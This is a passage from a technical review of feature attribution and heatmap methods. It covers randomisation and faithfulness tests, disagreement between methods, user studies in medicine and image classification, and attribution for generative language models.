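If 3 of 20 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/21, or about 0.19, so the finding could easily be an artefact. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

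The paper tries this on *probes* rather than heatmaps. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a language model's internal activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. BERT's activations did carry information about whether the review was positive, but a random network could also pass on enough of that information from the words for a probe to find.

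For attributions, the paper suggests setting T to the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs. This would not work well for testing what a model has learned, because a good method should describe a random network accurately too. Occlusion scores, for example, are by definition the effects of removing single inputs, so for those changes the correlation is perfect in both trained and random networks, and p is always 1. The comparison makes more sense when T reflects a claim about learning, such as the share of the total score that falls on the dog. If that share is just as high in random networks, the heatmap is no evidence that the network learned to look at dogs.

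## Why do methods disagree, and can tests decide between them?

Attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, either because they measure different things or because the scores are unstable. Tests of *faithfulness* are meant to measure how well the scores reflect what the model uses, but these tests also make assumptions, and different tests can rank the same methods differently.

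### How much methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS (seven variables on each of 4,937 criminal defendants) and German Credit (20 variables on each of 1,000 loan applicants), as well as one dataset of sentences from news articles and one of everyday photographs.

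The researchers first asked data scientists what they count as a disagreement, and turned the answers into six measures. Suppose method A scores a loan applicant's income 9, debts −6, years in the job 4 and age 1, while method B scores them 8, −3, −5 and 1. Each method ranks the variables by the size of their scores, and the first four measures look only at the top three.

| Measure | What it measures | Value |
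|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that also has the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists have in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of variables in the same order | 0.83 |
| Rank correlation | 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones | 0.8 |

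For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. On the news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, while random rankings of a 44-word sentence would give about 0.02. On COMPAS, two random lists of the top five variables out of seven would have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average, so a high value there is weak evidence that two methods agree.

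On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of COMPAS explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the times it was shown and gradient times input 7% of the times it was shown. Their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and that the explanation matched their intuition (32%).

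Of the 19 practitioners who answered questions about their daily work, 14 had seen disagreements. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way to decide, and two suggested other measures, such as faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, which is 12 of the 14 people.

### Different questions

Sampling noise cannot explain most of these disagreements, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stabilized. For COMPAS, they computed exact Shapley values from all 128 combinations of variables.

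Differences in what the methods measure explain the disagreement more clearly. On both tables, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two estimate contribution. The pattern appeared even in logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted into a probability.

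Deng and colleagues assume that only one faithful attribution exists, so they infer from such discrepancies that some methods must be unfaithful. The earlier linear model, 3a + 2b, is a counterexample to that assumption. Its sensitivities and its contributions are both correct, yet they can rank a and b differently.

Agreement is also weak evidence that the scores are right. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model relies on that pixel. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between methods to a model's training objective, so developers can increase agreement without improving any of the methods.

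### Scores that change between runs or encodings

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP use random numbers, so their scores for the same prediction can differ between runs. Repeating the run reveals this noise. In the example f = 2·x1 + x2²·x3 at the input (1, 2, 3), each order of adding the variables assigns the joint effect of 12 entirely to x2 or entirely to x3. With 25 random orders, x2 and x3 could easily score 7.2 and 4.8 in one run and 4.8 and 7.2 in the next, although their Shapley values are both 6.

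Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested what happens when only the encoding of the data changes. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they added a constant m = −1 to every pixel and changed the biases in the first layer to cancel the shift:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Shifting a model's inputs and adjusting its biases to compensate doesn't change its outputs or gradients. For example, a unit with a weight of 2 and no bias outputs 1 for a pixel value of 0.5. If we subtract 1 from the pixel and set the bias to 2, the output is still 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1.

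Shifting the data by the same amount at every pixel changed the maps from gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, but not those from the gradient and guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gave the same map as before, because the value for black moved with the data, from 0 to −1. That map did change when the shift varied from pixel to pixel.

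Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should respond to such a shift only if the model does. But in the shifted data, zero stands for white instead of black, so a zero baseline compares the digit with a different picture, and each map may be right for its own comparison. A user who doesn't know the encoding, though, cannot tell which comparison the map shows.

### Small changes to the input

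Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in 512 photographs by a small amount. The network still predicted the same class with about the same confidence. But on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 with each method tested: the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

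That overlap is still far above the roughly 2% expected by chance, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that the maps kept their overall shape. Their result therefore gives more reason to distrust interpretations of single pixels than of large areas. Methods that remove parts of the image can be unstable too. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added slight noise to handwritten digits, and the maps from LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically.

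A map that changes after a small change in the input can still be correct. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two numbers, x1 and x2. At (1.01, 1) the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, and at (1, 1.01) these values are swapped. The output is 1.01 in both cases, and both gradients are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same point about their own results: each map correctly describes the network at its own input, but the network's behaviour changes quickly between nearby inputs.

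Smoothing can make the scores more stable. In this example, SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 would give about 0.53 and 0.47 at one point and 0.47 and 0.53 at the other. These scores describe the model's average behaviour over a small neighbourhood, which may be more useful than its behaviour at one point. But a stable method is not necessarily faithful, since one that always returned the same map would be perfectly stable. Sarpong and Commey also note that people can deliberately change explanations while hardly changing the prediction.

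### Deletion and insertion

In a *deletion test*, the analyst removes the highest-scored variables first and records the target score after each step. If the model uses those variables, the target score should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the target-score curve. An *insertion test* starts from the baseline and adds the highest-scored variables first, so a large area is better.

The table shows both tests applied to the three-variable example, where removing a variable means setting it to zero. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, and straight lines connect the points.

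| Ranking, highest first | Outputs during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x3, x1 | 14, 2, 2, 0 | 3.7 | 0, 0, 12, 14 | 6.3 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 14, 2, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 0, 0, 2, 14 | 3.0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 14, 12, 0, 0 | 6.3 | 0, 2, 2, 14 | 3.7 |

Of these rankings, x2, x1, x3 does best on the deletion test and worst on the insertion test. Once x2 is removed, x3 has no effect, so the deletion curve falls faster if x1 is removed next. But the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all rank x1 last. Both tests also depend only on the order of the scores, so the gradient scores (2, 12, 4) and the integrated gradients scores (2, 8, 4) produce identical curves.

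With real images, the bigger problem is that removing pixels creates unfamiliar inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an existing classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network of the same design, trained on similarly altered images, reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels evidently held plenty of information about the class, so the original classifier failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

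The choice of replacement can favour particular methods. If a deletion test uses the same grey squares as occlusion, removing occlusion's top-scored patch causes the largest possible first drop by definition. Occlusion would lose this advantage if the test used blurring instead.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), to avoid unfamiliar inputs:

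1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other percentages, and compare the fall in accuracy with the effect of removing random pixels.

A sharper fall in accuracy counts as a better result. The researchers tested 18 variants of attribution methods on photographs of general objects, food and birds, and trained each network five times. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random selection, and no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did much better than random selection. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

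The test measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that produced the attributions. In the earlier example where x1 and x2 are always equal and the model uses only x1, a faithful attribution gives x1 all the credit. But if the analyst removes x1 and retrains, the new model can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so the attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy later, when the last copy of the information is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about which features are important in the dataset than about the particular model.

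ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better than the method it proposed on a set of small images. Smoothing the proposed method's maps closed the gap. Smooth maps probably do better because a retrained network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot fill in a large hole. Consistent with this, the two successful variants in Hooker and colleagues' study tended to remove whole objects.

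Later concerns about replacing every removed input with the same fixed value led to an alternative called ROAD (remove and debias), according to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024). But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAD and ROAR are persistently biased towards blurry maps.

### Data with known answers

Researchers can also build a dataset in which they know which variables determine the right answer, and check whether those variables get high scores. The artificial DNA sequences described earlier are an example. These tests don't require removing variables, so they avoid giving the model unfamiliar inputs. However, the researchers know only which variables determine the right answer, and a trained model may use others.

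The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR show how this can go wrong. Each example had 16 variables:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The right answer was the sign of z. The list of numbers a was zero except in the first four places, so only the first four variables contained z. The researchers treated these four as the important ones and built the worst possible ranking by putting the other 12 first. When they removed variables in this order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy stayed steady until they removed the first of the four informative variables. The researchers concluded that only the test with retraining had shown that the ranking was bad.

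But the disturbance η can affect all 16 variables, so a linear model can use the other 12 as suppressors, to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. If it does, removing them damages that model, and the test without retraining correctly detects the damage. The retrained model doesn't need them because the four informative variables alone are enough to cancel most of the disturbance. The ranking is a bad guide to where the information about z is, but it may still be a good description of the original model.

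Tests against known answers are more conclusive when researchers build the answers into the model. In the earlier test with part of the image cut off, the classifier could not use the bottom rows of pixels, so any credit assigned to them was an error. The correct positive scores are harder to specify. Shapley values will do better on a benchmark that counts an equal split of the joint effect of x2 and x3 as correct, while integrated gradients will do better on one that counts a split of 8 and 4 as correct.

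### Removing words from language models

Text raises the same problem, because a review with most of its words missing is not normal text. In *ICE*, a test for language models, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare the highest-scored words with random selections of the same size. Random selections produce strange text too, so some of the effect of the strangeness cancels out. The researchers kept the top 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words), removed the rest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

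retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full text − score with empty input)

In their example, a model gives a positive film review a score of 0.78, the empty input 0.50, and the kept tokens alone 0.72. The kept tokens therefore preserve 0.22 of the full review's 0.28 increase over the empty input, a retention of 79%. The test repeats the calculation for 50 random selections of tokens. If the highest-scored tokens beat 46 of them, the *win rate* is 92%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

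Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using scores from gradients and attention weights. They removed tokens by deleting them or replacing them with passages from other texts. The table gives some win rates for attention.

| Model and task | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, logical relation between two sentences | 86.4% | 42.6% |
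| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, logical relation between two sentences | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral, news topics | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The same attribution can thus look very good or worse than chance, depending on how the analyst removes tokens. But the 44-point gap in the first row is exceptional. Across 21 comparisons on short texts, deletion raised the win rate by a median of only 1.7 points.

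With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 "anti-faithful", but only two were below 40%, and many of the others are better described as close to chance.

They also checked whether the highest-scored tokens matched the words that people had marked as reasons for the answer. On the sentence-pair task, this match had almost no correlation with the win rate, with an absolute value below 0.04 in all three models. The win rate is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, as the table shows, so this does not prove that matching people's reasons is unrelated to faithfulness. But it gives developers no reason to trust an attribution just because the highlighted words look sensible.

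*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a different fault in two tests that use *soft perturbation*. These tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replace the numbers that represent it with zeros. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. In the test that rewards preserving the prediction, the result was 0.132 for random scores and about 0.09 for the gradient-based methods.

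Their correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 37% of three words on average. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 53% without changing their order. After the correction, random scores came last on average in the test of preserving the prediction. But in the companion test, which removes high-scored words, random scores still beat some attribution methods for both language models.

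Huang and Chan's own attribution method had the best average in that companion test. They acknowledge that their method's graded scores suit soft perturbation and may do less well in ordinary deletion and insertion tests.

A more radical solution is to train the model on text with missing words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct text in which a special symbol hides some of the tokens. The model learns to treat the symbol as missing information, so an analyst can replace a word with it without creating a kind of input the model has never seen. This does not help with existing models that were not trained this way.

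### What a passed test licenses

Passing a faithfulness test supports a claim about one model, one kind of data and one way of removing inputs. For Qwen 2.5 on sentence pairs, the tokens with the highest attention preserve the prediction better than random tokens in about 77% of comparisons, and the two kinds of removal agree. This result is a good reason to examine those tokens first. It does not validate the size of each score, because the test uses only the list of kept tokens, and it does not show what happened in any single sentence.

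*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* observes that users with many tests to choose from are still unsure how to proceed. The intended use can narrow the choice. A developer who wants to know how a deployed classifier responds to a covered watermark should cover it in several realistic ways without retraining the classifier. Retraining is more useful to a scientist who wants to know which pixels carry information about a disease, because it does not matter to the scientist which of two equivalent clues the original model used.

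## Do heatmaps help people judge predictions and find a model's faults?

A heatmap's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness, because a heatmap that is faithful to the model can be too noisy to read, and one that isn't can still draw a doctor's attention to a tumour. To measure usefulness, researchers have to give people a task and compare how well they do with and without a heatmap. People who see a heatmap usually see the model's prediction too, which may help them more than the heatmap does, so the comparison group should also see the prediction.

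### Pointing to the disease on an X-ray

Classifiers for medical images usually learn from one label per image, because outlining every abnormality takes experts a long time. Heatmaps seem to provide the missing locations without this extra work. The CheXlocalize benchmark, also used in newer work such as *MedicalPatchNet*, tests whether they do for ten findings on chest X-rays, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the reference gives a realistic standard for the heatmaps.

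The benchmark measures overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area two outlines share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Hit rate is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods tested, but its overlap was on average 24% lower than the three radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower.

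Grad-CAM performed worst on small abnormalities. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists'. The coarse grid behind the map makes low overlap likely for small targets. If each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a lesion measures 16 by 16, a map that highlights the right cell still has an overlap of only 0.25. Long or irregular shapes also lowered the scores. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was more than twice the radiologists'.

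When a heatmap doesn't match the expected region, the heatmap method may be at fault, or the classifier may be using something else in the image. The network recognised medical devices such as tubes very accurately, yet the highest-scoring pixel fell on the device in only 36% of cases. If the network detected the devices from other clues, a faithful heatmap should highlight those clues instead of the devices. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether heatmaps point to the expected region, but it can't show whether they explain the classifier's predictions.

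Some studies test only whether heatmaps look right. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray classifier and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review did not test whether a heatmap would help a clinician notice a wrong prediction.

### Deciding whether a label is correct

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to accept or reject an image classifier's labels. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw a Grad-CAM map or an optimised mask. Another group also saw a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier, and another saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label. The table gives each group's average accuracy on everyday ImageNet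 photographs and on photographs of 120 dog breeds.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Optimised mask | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly among the three kinds of map, but they did significantly better with the similar images than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with either the optimised masks or the similar images than with the confidence score alone.

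These figures come from a deliberately difficult mix of images. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had slightly altered the photograph to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any of the dog-breed groups. Anything that makes people more willing to accept labels therefore lowers their accuracy in this test.

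Nguyen and colleagues also set aside the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People were right 84.8% of the time with only the confidence score and up to 88.8% with heatmaps. But the map that ignored the classifier also beat the rule by at least about six points, so heatmaps may help by directing people's eyes to the object rather than by showing the classifier's reasons. On dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the rule.

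Experts did not benefit more from the heatmaps. Among 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% accuracy and the six who used similar images averaged 76.7%, though the groups were too small to be conclusive. How well a heatmap located the object was at most weakly correlated with how accurately people judged the label, with correlations no higher than 0.22.

One reason is that the heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the classifier was right or wrong. If a classifier calls a lorikeet a bee-eater, a heatmap that highlights the bird doesn't help a person tell which name is right. They can see the mistake by comparing the bird with pictures of real bee-eaters, which have different colours.

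### Learning to predict the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a stricter test of understanding. Participants studied 15 photographs in three batches of five, with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. After each batch, they guessed the model's output for seven new photographs without heatmaps. The study recruited 1,150 people online, and each person did one task and saw at most one kind of heatmap.

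In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. In the second, a model sorted leaves of similar shape into two plant families. In the third, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often people guessed the model's output correctly, averaged over the three tasks.

| Shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
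|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Map that ignores the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped people significantly in the task with huskies and wolves. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly in the task with leaves. No method helped in the task with foxes. The heatmap that did not depend on the model brought no clear benefit in any task, so the gains did not come just from people paying more attention to a photograph with a heatmap on it.

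Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows *where* the evidence is but not *what* it is. When a model relies on snow, a highlight on the snow reveals the rule. A highlight on a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model responds to the ear's shape, width or colour, and the other species has ears too. They measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps tended to be less useful when similarity was greater. Similarity was highest for the foxes. They tested only three pairs of classes, so this explanation is plausible but not proven. Automatic faithfulness scores explained usefulness much less well, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores in a deletion test.

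A heatmap shows where a model responded but not what it responded to, so viewers may supply their own reason. A doctor who sees a highlight on the edge of a mole may conclude that the classifier noticed an irregular border, although it could have responded to a hair or a ruler mark in the same place. For medical images, *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) describes methods like Grad-CAM as measurement tools that do not form an explanation by themselves. On this view, the viewer's reason is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested.

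### Doctors and patients with heatmaps

In medicine, the user wants the right diagnosis and may not care how the model works. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two large online experiments on skin photographs. In one, 623 people without medical training decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone received advice from a classifier that was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. The advice came with the classifier's confidence alone, a Grad-CAM map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how the advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

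| Form of advice | All photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Nearly all of the help came from the prediction itself. Adding the heatmap increased the benefit by less than one point compared with the bare prediction, and the study found no significant overall difference between the four forms. The other two columns suggest why a more persuasive explanation is risky. The written text was the most convincing form, and it helped most when the classifier was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. The heatmap also helped when the classifier was right and hurt when it was wrong, but these effects were so small that they could be due to chance.

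In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves. Without help, their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases. Advice raised this by 21.5 points on average, and the prediction alone brought the largest gain. But the doctors became significantly more confident only with Grad-CAM maps or written explanations, so a heatmap can evidently raise a doctor's confidence without improving the diagnosis.

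Wrong advice hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, but it may also be because the doctors were seldom right to begin with, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They also did not follow a lot of good advice. The classifier was right in about 79% of cases, but even with its help, the doctors' first choice was right in only about a third.

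In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues found that ignoring correct advice can do more harm than following wrong advice. They had 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with a bare prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made people less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding, but did not save time. This is good evidence for marking the relevant place on a scan, but the marks were not necessarily attribution scores, so a classifier's heatmap might not work as well.

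AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a similar pattern in an earlier study by Gaube's group. Annotated advice on chest X-rays significantly helped doctors who were not radiologists but helped radiologists only slightly.

The largest reported benefit from actual heatmaps comes from the study with the weakest design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM and then read them again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, or from about 30 errors to one, and they read about 25% faster. Because the heatmaps always came second, part of the improvement may come from seeing the same images again. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by randomising the order.

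These results make more sense if a heatmap partly persuades people to accept the prediction. This helps when the model is usually right and the user is too sceptical, but does harm when the model is wrong and the user is too trusting. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of text tasks by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations improved people's results because they made people accept the model's answer more often, whether or not it was correct. Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues found that trust, reliance and performance varied even among clinicians doing the same task, though the explanations in that study compared ultrasound images with typical examples instead of highlighting pixels.

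### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Developers have a different task, which is to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs to which they had added a spurious feature (a short text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) that always went with one class. To confirm that each faulty model had learned the feature, they added it to other images, and the model switched to that class in at least 85% of cases.

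When the researchers knew what to look for, heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation could reveal the tag and the stripes. They worked less well for the blur, which has no clear outline. On images without the spurious feature, the maps of faulty and sound models did not differ enough to reveal the fault. An attribution only scores what is in the image, so a developer whose test images have no hospital tag cannot see one highlighted.

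The opposite error also occurred when heatmaps of good models sometimes highlighted a tag that the model did not rely on. Similarly, the watermark in the earlier experiments received high scores regardless of its role in training. A developer who treated every highlighted tag as a fault would reject good models.

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the task to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw different kinds of explanation, and the rest saw only the predictions. No explanation helped participants detect the faulty models unless they had been warned about spurious features, and SmoothGrad did not help even then. The only method that showed evidence of helping after a warning measures how much a model responds to a concept the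 user specifies, such as stripes, and that evidence was limited to visible features.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious features. Its measure compares how well different explanations reveal such features. But even if a heatmap contains the information, a person has to notice it, and the 200 participants did not notice it.

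*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier. For example, a smiley face stuck anywhere on a photograph made the model output "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a fork in the scene made it output "cicada" 31% of the time. Other faults depended on the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture.

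Researchers tested 16 attribution methods under favourable conditions, using images that already contained a planted patch. They automatically compared each map with the patch's true position and found that most methods were little better than an edge detector, if at all. But a map that marks only part of a smiley-face patch can match its outline badly and still alert a developer to the fault, so the comparison does not measure how many people would have missed it.

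The experiment with people used a different kind of tool, called *feature synthesis*. These tools construct new images that produce a chosen output, so they can reveal a trigger that no available image contains. Casper and colleagues had people try to identify the triggers from these images. They found the tools more useful than attribution methods, though still far from reliable. They also question what a heatmap adds once the developer has images with the trigger. If the model labels every photograph with a smiley face "bullfrog", the developer may be able to find the trigger just by looking at the errors.

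### Faults that heatmaps did uncover

People have nevertheless used heatmaps to find real faults that nobody had planted, such as a model's reliance on the source tag on the horse photographs or the padding around the aeroplane pictures. The researchers then confirmed these faults by editing the images. Both features were visible, separate from the object and present in many of the images the researchers inspected, so a person could name the suspected cause and edit it.

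The snow behind the wolves has the same properties. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a classifier that used such backgrounds, before and after showing them LIME explanations. According to Colin and colleagues, the explanations helped people notice the bias. Their own husky and wolf experiment used a better measure and supports this finding. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps could predict the model's answers on new photographs.

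Attributions have also helped people with data other than images. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which attributions made people better at detecting fake reviews and at predicting the risk of low blood oxygen from tables of medical data. In a study of house prices, however, they helped little and sometimes made people less accurate.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that developers who already suspect that a model relies on a visible feature compute heatmaps on images that contain it, for the class it is supposed to favour. Sound models can produce the same highlight, so developers still have to confirm the suspicion with edited images.

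## What do attributions to words show about language models?

A classifier makes one prediction per input, so there is one output to explain, but a language model makes a separate prediction for every token it writes. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this with the longer text. A 200-token answer involves 200 predictions, and every token but the last is also an input to later predictions.

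For a prompt x and an answer with the tokens y1, …, yT, the log probability of the whole answer is a sum with one term per token:

log p(y1, …, yT | x) = Σt log p(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1)

An analyst can explain one of these terms or the whole sum, and can attribute it to the prompt alone or to both the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

### Which question does a score answer?

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst states five things: the target score, what stays fixed, which output to explain, how the model generates text, and which parts of the text can receive credit. Nguyen calls this statement an *Attribution Contract*. The paper's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir".

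| Question | Target score | Held fixed | Can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier tokens helped predict "noir"? | Log probability of "noir" | Nothing | The prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Given "Le chien est", which prompt tokens led to "noir"? | Log probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | The prompt |
| Which prompt tokens led to the whole translation? | Log probability of the translation | The translation | The prompt |

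For the first question, the scores concentrate on "Le chien est", because these words make a French adjective likely to follow. For the second, they concentrate on "black", which determines the colour. The model, method and predicted word are the same in both cases.

Nguyen describes the *self-attribution fallacy*, in which a user sees high scores on the model's own words and concludes that the prompt did not matter. Suppose a summary contains a false statement, and a heatmap gives the words just before it most of the total score. Those words helped predict the statement, but the model may also have misread a passage of the source document. To look for such a passage, the user has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document.

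Holding words fixed also has a drawback, because it hides any influence the prompt had through them. If the model misreads a date in the document, it may write a wrong birth year and then work out a wrong age from it. With the year held fixed, the date may get little credit for the age, although the error began with misreading the date.

### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE, a small language model, as it answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. When every earlier token could receive credit, 29% of the total (ignoring signs) went to the model's own tokens, 25% to the question, and 10% to the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The remaining 36% went to tokens that mark the format of the conversation, especially the one that opens the text, which receives a lot of attention but has no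 content.

Holding the model's own tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the two top-five lists shared 56% of their tokens on average. In integrated gradients, holding a token fixed means giving it its actual value in the baseline, so this is another case of a baseline changing the scores.

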